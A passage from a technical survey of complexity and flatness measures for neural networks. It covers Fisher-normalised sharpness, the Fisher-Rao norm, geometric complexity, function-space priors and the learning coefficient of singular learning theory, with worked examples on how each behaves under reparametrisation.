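Damping probably has a large effect on the reported estimates. On MNIST, the estimates for batch sizes of 128 and 512 are 12,285 and 71,656, and the Hessian traces are 24.6 and 143.7. Each estimate is about 499 times the corresponding trace, so dividing by the Fisher matrix F did little more than multiply the trace by a constant. The paper's explanation is that F is roughly equal in all directions. A dominant damping term would have the same effect and seems more likely, because F should grow and shrink with the Hessian near a good fit.

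The paper also tries to prove that SGD is more likely to reach minima that are flat in this sense, and that such minima generalise better. The first proof finds that the probability of ending near a minimum is proportional to 1/√det H. It then inserts det F into the numerator and denominator and drops one of the two factors. The paper acknowledges that the original expression depends on H alone. Its generalisation bound, as printed, has the sharpness in the denominator, so the bound gets smaller as sharpness rises, which contradicts the paper's description.

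### Why the ratio can reduce to a rank

We could avoid damping by using the pseudo-inverse F⁺, which inverts F in the directions where it is not zero and ignores the others. A second difficulty then appears, the one that Section 4 met under squared loss. Suppose that the model's distribution p equals the true one. For log loss, the Hessian is the average of −∇²log p over the truth, and

−∇²log p = g·gᵀ − (∇²p)/p,

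where g is the gradient of log p. The average of g·gᵀ is F. The average of (∇²p)/p over p itself is the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1, so it is zero. Hence H = F.

Every eigenvalue of F⁺H is then either 1 or 0, so the trace is the number of eigenvalues equal to 1. The measure therefore reduces to the rank of the Hessian, which is invariant under coordinate changes but coarse (Section 3). In the running example, it is 1 at every minimum on the curve ab = 1.

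If H and F do not match exactly, the ratio can depend on more than the rank. For a softmax classifier, H equals F, computed on the training inputs, plus a term that weights the second derivatives of the network's outputs by its errors. Any information in the ratio beyond the rank therefore comes from the network's remaining errors, which shrink as it fits its data.

### Using gradients instead of the Hessian

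Jang and colleagues keep the pseudo-inverse but replace the Hessian. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training example i, their information-geometric sharpness is

(1/N)·Σ gᵢᵀF⁺gᵢ.

The measure is invariant even though the pseudo-inverse F⁺ does not follow the transformation rule. F⁺ breaks the rule because it depends on which directions are at right angles, and that changes with the coordinates. The measure is unaffected because a step that changes no prediction on the training inputs also changes no training loss, so every gᵢ lies in the subspace where F⁺ inverts F. Jang and colleagues also prove invariance under any smooth, invertible symmetry, which includes rescaling single units.

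They chose this form because of Takeuchi's information criterion, which estimates the expected generalisation gap in large samples as tr(H⁻¹C)/N, where C is the average of g·gᵀ. The new measure replaces H with F and averages over the training data. If the model contains the true distribution, H, C and F are equal and the estimated gap becomes d/N, where d is the parameter count, as in Akaike's older criterion.

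Jang and colleagues give a second argument, based on margins. They move the weights along an eigenvector of F until a training example lies on the decision boundary, and use F to measure the length of this step. Small sharpness implies that these steps are long, so flipping a label requires a large change in the predicted distribution. The calculation treats the loss as linear over the whole step, which is doubtful when the step is long.

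For very large networks, the measure turns out to contain little beyond the training loss. Suppose that there are enough parameters to adjust the outputs on each training example independently. F⁺ then separates the examples, and the formula reduces to

Σ (1/qᵢ − 1),

where qᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example i. With 100 examples, the value is 1.01 if every qᵢ is 0.99, and 11.1 if every qᵢ is 0.9. Since the loss on an example is −log qᵢ, two networks with the same training losses have the same sharpness, however differently they behave on new data. This does not contradict the correlation with the gap that Jang and colleagues report, because networks can differ in their training losses, and smaller networks do not meet the condition.

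### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, avoid the inverse altogether. The square of their Fisher–Rao norm is θᵀFθ. In the running example this is

(a, b)·F·(a, b)ᵀ = (ab + ba)² = 4(ab)²,

which is 4 at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and everywhere else on the curve of minima.

The general reason is that multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no biases by 1 + ε, for small ε, changes its output f by (L + 1)εf. For squared loss with noise of variance 1, the squared Fisher–Rao norm is therefore (L + 1)² times the average of f². Liang and colleagues conclude that two settings of the same network that compute the same function must have the same Fisher–Rao norm. The path norm lacks this property, as Section 4 showed with (−1, 5) and (−1, 7). The Fisher–Rao norm is zero at both. But the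 factor L + 1 makes the Fisher–Rao norm depend on the parameter map. For example, the slope c has squared norm c² if we train it directly and 4c² if we write it as ab.

The norm also changes under nonlinear coordinate changes. With u = log a and v = log b, every entry of F is (ab)², and the squared norm becomes c²(log c)². For slopes of 0.5 and 1, the squared norm is 1 and 4 in the original coordinates but 0.12 and 0 in the new ones, so the order reverses.

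The formula treats the whole parameter vector as a displacement from the origin. Small displacements transform by J, but a large one does so only if the change of coordinates is linear and keeps the origin fixed. For example, adding 1 to both parameters would change the formula's value at (1, 1) from 4 to 16. Liang and colleagues claim exact invariance only for linear changes, and an "infinitesimal" version for others, because the length of each small step is invariant. When Jang and colleagues applied nonlinear changes to trained networks, the Fisher–Rao norm, the Hessian trace, and the measures of Petzka and of Rangamani all changed substantially, but Jang and colleagues' own measure did not.

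Liang and colleagues also connect the norm with generalisation. For deep linear networks with p inputs and N training examples, they bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. If the norm is at most (L + 1)γ, the complexity is at most γ√(p/N), whatever the width and depth. A deep linear network computes a linear function and the norm limits the size of its outputs, so the result is close to a classical bound for linear models. They found a direct bound difficult for ReLU networks, so they bound the complexity of a smaller class, such as networks with a limited path norm, and add a term for how badly that class approximates the rest.

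Under squared loss, the norm equals L + 1 times the typical size of the network's outputs. We can compute that size from the outputs, without using the weights, coordinates or a metric.

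## Which measures depend only on the function the network computes?

Some measures of complexity depend only on a network's outputs. These include the classification margin, the sensitivity of the output to the input, and the length of the shortest description of the function. Each has the same value for all weights that compute the same function, as full invariance requires (Section 2). Another measure, the probability of drawing the function at random, is the same whichever weights training produced, but it depends on how the network maps weights to functions.

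### Measures of a whole family

Like the VC dimension (Section 2), Rademacher complexity is invariant but has the same value for every network in a family, so neither can rank two of them. For classifiers with outputs of 1 or −1, the Rademacher complexity on m inputs is

R = E[max over f of (1/m)·Σ σᵢf(xᵢ)],

where each σᵢ is 1 or −1 at random and f ranges over the family. It is 1 if the family can fit every possible labelling.

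We can turn the running example into a classifier by labelling positive outputs 1 and all others −1. On positive inputs, the family then contains only two classifiers, "always 1" and "always −1". Its VC dimension is 1, because no member gives two inputs different labels, and its Rademacher complexity on 100 inputs is about 0.08. Both measures are computed from the whole family, so they are the same whether we train c or the product ab. They also don't depend on which of the two classifiers training produces, even if one is always right and the other always wrong.

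For large networks, the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are also close to their maximum. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Its 128 possible inputs can be labelled in 2¹²⁸ ways, and the network can produce almost all of these labellings. If it could produce all of them, its VC dimension would be 128 and its Rademacher complexity 1, and bounds based on either would be trivial. We could restrict the family to networks with a small norm, but we would then be ranking networks by their norm.

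### The margin

Let s_j(x) be the score a network gives to class j. The margin on an example x with correct label y is

γ(x, y) = s_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of s_j(x).

The margin is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. To get one number for the network, we can take the smallest or the average margin over the training set. This measure takes the least compute of those discussed here, since it needs one forward pass per example.

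The margin depends on the scale of the scores (Section 3). One remedy is to divide it by a product of spectral norms, as in a bound by Bartlett and colleagues, but this product changes when we rescale a single hidden unit. Dividing instead by the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the input avoids using the weights. If the margin is 2 and the gradient has length 4, the decision boundary is about 0.5 away from the example. Doubling all the scores gives 4/8, the same distance. This distance is exact if the scores are linear in the input, and otherwise an approximation near the example.

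### Sensitivity to the input

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, use the gradient itself as a measure of complexity. Their geometric complexity is

GC = (1/N)·Σ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖²,

where f gives the network's outputs before any final activation, and the squared norm adds up the squares of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a linear function f(x) = Ax + b, it is the sum of the squared entries of A.

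In the running example, the geometric complexity is c². It is 1 at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and 0 at (−1, 5) and (−1, 7). Unlike the Fisher–Rao norm, it does not change if we train the slope directly.

Flatness limits this kind of sensitivity (Section 4), but only loosely. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* considers the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small change of input, averaged over the training examples. For an exact fit under squared loss, this average is at most

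‖W‖ · √(average of 1/‖x‖²) · √(trace of the Hessian),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the first layer. If every input in the running example is 1, the bound is a·√(a² + b²). It is 1.41 at (1, 1), 100 at (10, 0.1) and 1.00 at (0.1, 10), although the true sensitivity is 1 at all three points.

Computing the geometric complexity exactly takes about one backward pass per output for each example. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of input space, so a batch has the same geometric complexity as the full dataset if its examples fall into these regions in the same proportions. The Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere, is hard to compute. Dherin and colleagues note that only loose upper bounds are available for neural networks.

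Geometric complexity uses the gradient only at the training examples, so it does not measure how the function behaves between them. Suppose the target function is f(x) = x. This line has a geometric complexity of 1, but a staircase that is flat around each training input and jumps steeply in between can fit the same data with a geometric complexity of 0. Evaluating the gradient on new inputs would reveal some of the jumps.

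### The objection from input representation

The main objection to such measures comes from Dinh and colleagues: the gradient with respect to the input depends on how we describe the inputs (Section 3). Suppose we describe an input x by new numbers u, and adjust the network so that its predictions stay the same. By the chain rule,

∇ᵤf = ∇ₓf · (∂x/∂u).

The second factor depends only on our description of the data. It changes if we standardise the inputs (give each one mean 0 and variance 1) or whiten them (also remove the correlations between them). If the conversion is nonlinear, the factor can differ between examples.

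This can change which of two networks looks simpler. Suppose that in the training data x₁ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and x₂ always equals x₁/5, and that the correct output is 2x₁. Network A computes 2x₁ and network B computes x₁ + 5x₂. Both fit the training data exactly, but their outputs differ on new data where x₂ is not x₁/5. To standardise the inputs, we replace x₂ with u₂ = 5x₂ and leave x₁ alone.

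| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Function of the original inputs | 2x₁ | x₁ + 5x₂ |
| Geometric complexity | 4 | 26 |
| Function of the standardised inputs | 2x₁ | x₁ + u₂ |
| Geometric complexity | 4 | 2 |

Network B is the more complex network in the original units but the simpler one in the standardised units, even though neither network's predictions have changed. The distance to the decision boundary also depends on the units, but the raw margin does not, because it is calculated only from the scores.

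The problem is less severe than the one with weights, because two networks being compared usually receive the same inputs in the same units, whereas each can have its own hidden scaling. We may also know something about which changes of input are small, but Euclidean distance is often a poor guide to this. Dinh and colleagues cite a finding that shifting an image by one to four pixels can move it a long way in Euclidean distance, although the picture hardly changes.

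### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the function f. It depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every function. Changing the units of the inputs also has little effect, because a short program can convert them. The objection above therefore largely doesn't apply to Kolmogorov complexity. However, no algorithm can compute it for every function.

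Researchers use computable substitutes instead. Valle Pérez and colleagues list the outputs of their Boolean network for all 128 inputs, which gives a string of n = 128 bits, and apply a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. The algorithm splits the string into "words", each of which is roughly the shortest piece that has not appeared before. The complexity is

K_LZ = log₂(n) · (N₁ + N₂)/2,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of words when reading the string forwards and backwards. A constant string gets the value log₂(n), which is 7 here. A string with 12 words in each direction gets 84.

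The string of outputs depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. If a network with seven input bits outputs the first bit, listing the inputs in numerical order gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses well. With the inputs in a random order, the string for the same function would look random. Valle Pérez and colleagues report that the choice of order has a negligible effect for simple orders such as the numerical one.

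They also tried other substitutes:

- the entropy of the outputs, which depends only on the share of ones and so gives 0101… the highest possible value
- the number of operations in a short Boolean expression for the function
- how often the output changes when one or two input bits change
- the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label.

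These measures correlate with each other but do not always agree. All can miss regularities that would allow a short program to generate the outputs. For example, the digits of π have high Lempel–Ziv complexity, although a short program can generate them. Listing every output is feasible only for small problems, because each extra binary input doubles the length of the list. For images, Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used the critical sample ratio on a sample of 1,000.

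### The probability of drawing the function at random

Suppose we draw a network's weights w at random from a distribution p(w), usually the one used to initialise training. The prior probability of a function f is the probability that these weights compute it:

P(f) = ∫ 1[w computes f]·p(w) dw.

The bracket is 1 if w computes f and 0 otherwise. The integral covers all the weights that compute f, so it makes no difference which of them training found. Zhang, Reid and colleagues demonstrated this in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) by rescaling a network trained on 500 MNIST images by a factor of 5.9. Its sharpness jumped, but P(f) did not change at first. Further training then briefly changed the function, because the rescaled weights had steep gradients.

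A bound connects this probability with generalisation. If we fix P before seeing m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits them all has an error rate on new data of at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For the Boolean network, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(f) by sampling up to 10¹⁰ sets of weights and counting how often each function appeared. They fitted a curve to the results, which gives the most likely function a probability of about 1.1%. With 64 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on that function's error rate is 0.12. For a function with the average probability, 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound is 1.43, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

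The bound holds for any fixed distribution over functions, so it does not by itself explain why networks generalise. We also need to know why functions that fit real data would have a high probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues appeal to a result from algorithmic information theory, under which

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃ is a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Complex functions must then have low probabilities. The result requires that the rule for turning weights into functions is itself simple, and that many weights give the same function. It does not prove that a network favours simple functions, but their samples show that this one does.

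### Dependence on the architecture and the prior

P(f) is the same for all weights that compute f in one network, but it can differ between networks that describe the same family of functions. In the classifier version of the running example, suppose we draw a and b from a standard Gaussian. The label is 1 only if both are positive, so "always 1" has probability 1/4 and "always −1" has probability 3/4. If we instead draw the slope c from a standard Gaussian, each classifier has probability 1/2. P(f) is therefore invariant under a change of parameter map only if the new weight distribution gives the same distribution over functions.

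The standard deviation of the weights can matter too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied it in a ten-layer tanh network with seven binary inputs. At a standard deviation of 1, P(f) falls roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the function. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel and random networks are spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times more likely than average, but complex functions are so numerous that random networks mostly compute those. Trained networks that started from the larger standard deviation also did worse on simple tasks. With ReLU units, changing the standard deviation made little difference to P(f).

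The probability of a function under random weights also depends on how the inputs are represented. Take a linear classifier with two Gaussian weights and no bias. The probability that it gives the label 1 to both (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0.25. If we divide the second coordinate of each point by 5 and draw the weights from the same distribution, the probability rises to 0.44.

### Estimating the probability

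Estimating P(f) by counting random samples works only for small problems. If a network's outputs are real numbers, almost every function has probability zero, so Zhang and colleagues define a function by the labels it gives to a chosen set of training and test images. They approximate the network by an infinitely wide one, whose outputs under random weights follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Even so, they say that calculating P(f) takes a lot of computation.

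Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, offer a method for larger networks. They start at the trained weights, choose random directions, and measure the distance r they can go in each before the average KL divergence from the original predictions exceeds a tolerance. With n weights, the volume of the region within this tolerance is proportional to the average of rⁿ. A few very flat directions dominate this average, and random sampling almost always misses them, so the estimated volume is typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. Sampling flatter directions more often helps, but in many cases the result is still only a lower bound. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that the probability of randomly sampling weights in this region is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) at a tolerance of 0.01 nats.

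This local volume includes only weights connected to the trained ones by a straight line that stays within the region, so it is not invariant under rescaling. In the running example, with standard Gaussian weights and a tolerance of 0.005 nats, the region around (10, 0.1) has less than a ten-thousandth of the probability of the region around (1, 1). P(f) avoids this difference by adding up the probabilities of all the regions.

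### How easily training finds the function

None of these measures depends on the optimiser or the step size, although both affect which functions training can reach (Section 2). This matters less for P(f) if training tends to find functions in proportion to their prior probability. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether it does by training between 10⁴ and 10⁶ networks on the same data and counting how often each function appeared. They compared these frequencies with P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit the training set S. The two correlated well for several architectures, datasets and optimisers, but the frequencies also varied measurably with the optimiser and batch size, which P(f) cannot explain.

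Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks is unlikely to sample exactly in proportion to prior probability, because optimisers do not sample evenly within a region of low loss. They find it more plausible to make the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to its total prior probability.

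## Why is the learning coefficient of singular learning theory invariant?

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose Fisher matrix has no inverse, uses the learning coefficient λ to measure how fast the volume of a low-loss region shrinks as we tighten the loss tolerance. A coordinate change multiplies a very small volume by a nearly constant factor. This changes the volume but not the rate at which it shrinks, so λ stays the same.

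### The volume law

Let K(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model with parameters w, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters with K(w) below ε. If no parameters reproduce the truth exactly, K stands for the excess over its lowest value. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the following law for small ε:

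V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters d. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the law in Section 3. The derivation assumes that the parameter space is closed and bounded and that K is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point.

When m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. Lau and colleagues therefore describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. They illustrate the law with two losses. For K = x² + y², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For K = x²y⁴, the region is a cross around the two axes. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, its area is

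8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2).

The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has area 0.0003 and the cross has area 0.76. Dividing ε by a further 10,000 shrinks the disc by a factor of 10,000 but the cross by a factor of only about ten.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a minimum w* depends only on the low-loss volume inside a small ball around w*. For the loss x²y⁴, the LLC is 1/2 at (0, 1), where the loss behaves like x², and 1/4 at (1, 0), where it behaves like y⁴. It is also 1/4 at the origin. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) states that the learning coefficient of the whole parameter space is the smallest local value. This is because the minimum with the smallest exponent contributes almost all the volume when ε is small.

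In the running example, K = ½(ab − 1)², and the region is a thin strip along the curve ab = 1. Its area is about 0.40·√ε within a distance of 0.1 of (1, 1), and about 0.057·√ε within the same distance of (10, 0.1). The first area is about seven times the second, but both are proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 at both points, as it is everywhere else on the curve.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Now suppose that the right answer is zero and the network has no ReLU, so K = ½a²b². (With the ReLU, every negative a would give an output of zero, so V would not shrink to zero.) The minima are the lines a = 0 and b = 0. Near (1, 0) the region is again a strip of width proportional to √ε, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

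The two lines cross at the origin. Write δ for √(2ε), so that the region is where |ab| is less than δ. If a and b lie between −1 and 1, its area is

4δ·(1 + log(1/δ)).

The region has four arms, whose widths shrink in proportion to δ/a or δ/b away from the origin. Adding up these widths produces the logarithm, so λ is still 1/2 but m is 2. Reducing ε from 0.005 to 0.00005 divides √ε by ten but reduces the area only from 1.32 to 0.22.

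By the volume law, the origin, where the Hessian vanishes, has the same λ as (1, 0) and differs only in its multiplicity.

### The proof of invariance

Lau and colleagues prove that a coordinate change leaves λ and m unchanged. The proof has five steps.

1. Choose a small closed neighbourhood of the minimum and a coordinate change ψ = φ(w). Every point keeps its loss, so φ maps the old region of low loss exactly onto the new one.
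2. The volume Ṽ(ε) of the new region is the integral of |det J| over the old region, where J is the matrix of derivatives of ψ with respect to w.
3. Because φ and its inverse are smooth, |det J| is continuous and never zero. On the small neighbourhood it therefore stays between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂.
4. Hence c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε) for every ε.
5. If the two volumes had different values of λ or m, their ratio would tend to zero or infinity as ε shrank. The constants rule this out.

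A coordinate change usually turns a ball into another shape, so the argument also requires that the LLC not depend on the neighbourhood's shape. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) cites a proof that any sufficiently small neighbourhood gives the same value.

Lau and colleagues stress that V(ε) is not invariant at any fixed ε. For example, suppose the right answer is 2x and we train the slope c = ab directly, so K = ½(c − 2)². The table compares the width of the low-loss interval in two coordinates.

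| ε | Width in c | Width in log c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.400 | 0.201 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 |

The interval is about twice as wide in c as in log c at each tolerance, but dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the width by almost exactly 10 in both columns, which gives λ = 1/2.

In a large network the constants can be enormous. With a million parameters, the map from Section 3 that shrinks a ball of radius 1 around a minimum to radius 0.1 adds 2.3 million to −log V(ε) for small ε. A volume measured at any one tolerance can therefore depend almost entirely on the coordinates. But the map does not change λ, so we cannot use such maps to reorder minima by λ as Dinh and colleagues reordered them by sharpness.

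The proof uses only the loss and volumes, not a metric, so it also covers smooth symmetries (Section 1). These include rescaling single units and mixing the weights of an attention layer with invertible matrices, which adaptive sharpness could not handle.

### What the prior can change

We can measure V(ε) by prior probability instead of volume. If the prior density is continuous and positive at the minimum, it also lies between two positive constants nearby, so λ stays the same. This makes λ more robust than the evidence formulas in Section 3. If we change coordinates and put a uniform prior on the new parameters, the evidence changes but λ does not.

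The exception is a prior that vanishes at the minimum. Watanabe points out that the Jeffreys prior from Section 5 is zero at singularities, and that λ is then never less than d/2. Suppose a model has one parameter w and predicts the mean w² with noise of variance 1, and the true mean is zero. Then K = ½w⁴, and a uniform prior gives λ = 1/4. The Fisher information is 4w², so the Jeffreys density is proportional to |w|, and λ rises to 1/2, the value for a regular model with one parameter. The Jeffreys prior gives equal weight to distinguishable distributions, so it removes the advantage of distributions that many parameters produce, which is the advantage the learning coefficient measures.

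### The zeta function

Drawing the region and calculating its area works only for simple losses. Watanabe's theory uses an integral called the zeta function of the model:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z p(w) dw,

where p(w) is the prior density. When z is negative, K(w)^z is very large near the minima. As z decreases from zero, the integral stays finite until z reaches −λ. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) uses this as a definition: λ is the upper limit of the values of c for which K^(−c) has a finite integral near the minimum.

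For x²y⁴ with x and y uniform between 0 and 1, the integral splits into two factors:

ζ(z) = ∫x^(2z) dx · ∫y^(4z) dy = 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)).

The formula becomes infinite at z = −1/2 and z = −1/4. These points are called poles, and the largest is −λ, so λ = 1/4. For a²b² the formula is 1/(2z + 1)². The only pole is −1/2, and the factor 2z + 1 appears twice, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

We can see why the poles match the volume law by grouping the parameters by their value of K. If V(t) is proportional to t^λ, the volume density at K = t is proportional to t^(λ−1). The integral of t^z·t^(λ−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/(z + λ), which has a pole at −λ. If the integrand also includes m − 1 factors of −log t, the integral is a multiple of 1/(z + λ)^m.

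### Resolution of singularities

The loss x²y⁴ is easy to integrate because it is a product of powers of single variables. Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable map w = g(u) puts any analytic K into this form near its minima:

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) ··· u_d^(2k_d).

The map also stretches or compresses volume. Its volume factor, multiplied by the prior density, is a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) ··· u_d^(h_d)|. Each variable with k above zero has a ratio

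(h + 1)/2k,

where a larger k means that the loss stays low farther from u = 0, and a larger h means that less volume lies near u = 0. The learning coefficient is the smallest of these ratios, and m is the number of variables that share it. (Several patches of coordinates may be necessary to cover the minima. We then take the smallest ratio in any patch, and the largest number of variables that share it within one patch.) Since h and k are whole numbers, λ is rational.

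Substituting x = u and y = uv turns the loss x² + y², which is not a product of powers, into u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is always positive and does not affect the exponent. The volume factor is |u|, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. A second patch, with x and y swapped, covers the directions near the vertical axis and gives the same ratio.

This substitution sends the whole line u = 0 to the origin, so it is not a coordinate change. It leaves λ unchanged only because we kept the volume factor |u|. With a uniform density on u and v instead, h would be 0 and λ would fall to 1/2. Many maps can resolve the same K, but they all give the same λ and m, which Watanabe therefore calls birational invariants.

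λ is easier to calculate when K splits into two functions of separate parameters. If K is the sum of the two functions, λ is the sum of their learning coefficients. If K is their product, λ is the smaller of the two coefficients. Multiplying K by a factor that stays between two positive constants does not change λ.

*Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (Yamada and Watanabe, 2011) gives two examples where these rules apply. The first model predicts ax² + b·tanh(cx) with Gaussian noise, and the true function is zero. K then behaves like a² + (bc)². Each term contributes 1/2, so λ = 1.

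The second model replaces ax² with ax. When c is small, tanh(cx) is close to cx, so the two parts of the model can almost cancel, and K behaves like (a + bc)² + b²c⁶. The first term mixes all three parameters, but replacing a with a′ = a + bc is a coordinate change, so it does not affect λ. In the new coordinates, K behaves like a′² + b²c⁶. The first term contributes 1/2 and the second contributes the smaller of 1/2 and 1/6, so λ = 2/3. Both models have three parameters, and a regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

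### Bounds from the Hessian

The rank r of the Hessian, which Section 3 found to be invariant under coordinate changes at a minimum, sets limits on the LLC:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The lower bound was already known. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, a post from 2024, adds the upper bound with a proof.

Both bounds follow from a result called the splitting lemma. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) gives a version under which a coordinate change turns the loss near a minimum into

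‖u‖² + R(v),

up to a constant. Here u has r components, v has the other d − r, and R is a non-negative function whose Hessian is zero at the minimum. The coordinate change does not affect λ, and u and v are separate, so their contributions add up. The first term contributes r/2. The second cannot contribute less than zero, which gives the lower bound.

For the upper bound, suppose R is smooth. Since it is never negative and has no quadratic terms, it has no cubic terms either, so it grows no faster than a multiple of ‖v‖⁴. The volume where ‖v‖⁴ is below ε is proportional to ε^((d−r)/4), and a loss that grows more slowly has at least as much volume below ε. The table compares the bounds with the exact values.

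| Loss and minimum | r | Lower bound | λ | Upper bound | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² at (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½(ab − 1)² at (10, 0.1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| ½a²b² at (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| ½a²b² at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| x²y⁴ at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The lower bound is exact if the minima form a smooth curve or surface and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it, as on ab = 1. At the last two minima in the table, the Hessian gives no information about λ, which depends on higher-order terms.

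The bounds are far apart when a network has many zero eigenvalues. If 1,000 of a million eigenvalues are nonzero, λ can be anywhere from 500 to 250,250.

### Free energy

The learning coefficient matters in Bayesian statistics because it sets the price of complexity. For n training examples, average training loss L_n and best parameters w₀, Watanabe's formula for the free energy is

F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded as n grows.

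The first term measures fit, and the next two measure complexity and follow from the volume law. Apart from the fit and random fluctuations, the evidence is the average of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. This function is close to 1 where K is much less than 1/n and close to 0 where K is much greater, so its average is roughly V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm of the volume law at ε = 1/n gives the two complexity terms.

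Unlike Section 5's formula for the description length, this one still works when we write the slope as ab. With 10,000 examples and the right answer x, the λ log n term is 4.6 nats, half the 9.2 nats that a regular model with two parameters would pay. If the right answer is zero and the network has no ReLU, the multiplicity reduces the cost further, to 2.4 nats. (All these figures leave out the bounded term.)

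The same formula applies to the region around each minimum, with the LLC in place of λ, if the minimum is at least as degenerate as any others nearby. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use it to compare two solutions A and B. The logarithm of the posterior odds in favour of A is approximately

n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n.

If the two solutions have the same loss, the posterior gives more probability to the one with the lower LLC. With LLCs of 10 and 12 and 10,000 examples, the odds in its favor are about 10⁸ to 1. If the simpler solution's loss is higher by 0.001, it remains more probable up to about 20,000 examples. Beyond that, the other solution's better fit outweighs its complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* describes such reversals as phase transitions. In a regular model, every minimum has the same LLC, so this trade-off appears only in the lower-order terms.

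Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, not by sampling from a posterior. Wang and Murfet tested whether the preference carries over to gradient descent by training transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fitted the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest correctly, and the other checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Reweighting the training data to change the LLC of one algorithm relative to the other also changed the proportion of trained networks that used each. This supports the idea that gradient descent has a similar preference, but Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between gradient descent and posterior sampling as a hypothesis.

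### Error on new data

The free energy also determines how well a Bayesian model predicts. Watanabe notes that the average loss on the next example equals the average increase in free energy when we add that example to the training set. The term n·L_n(w₀) increases by L(w₀) on average, where L is the population loss. The term λ log n increases by λ·log((n + 1)/n), which is about λ/n. The average loss on new data is therefore

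L(w₀) + λ/n,

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. In the running example with 100 training examples, the excess over the best possible loss is about 0.005 nats, compared with 0.01 for a regular model with two parameters.

This is a stronger link to generalisation than any measure of flatness has, but it applies in the limit of many examples. The usual proof also assumes either that the model can represent the truth or that the variance of the log-likelihood meets a more general condition. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

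The formula also applies only to predictions averaged over the whole posterior. If we instead use the single set of weights with the lowest training loss, the excess loss is not λ/n but 1/(2n) times the average of the largest squared value that a random process takes over all the optimal parameters. Watanabe explains that this excess loss is larger than the Bayesian one in singular models, because choosing the best-fitting point in a large set of equivalent parameters leaves more room to fit noise. The theory therefore does not imply that a network trained to a minimum has an excess loss of λ/n. Lau and colleagues expect λ to be useful outside the Bayesian setting, but say that nobody knows whether it is still connected to generalisation there.

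### The singular fluctuation

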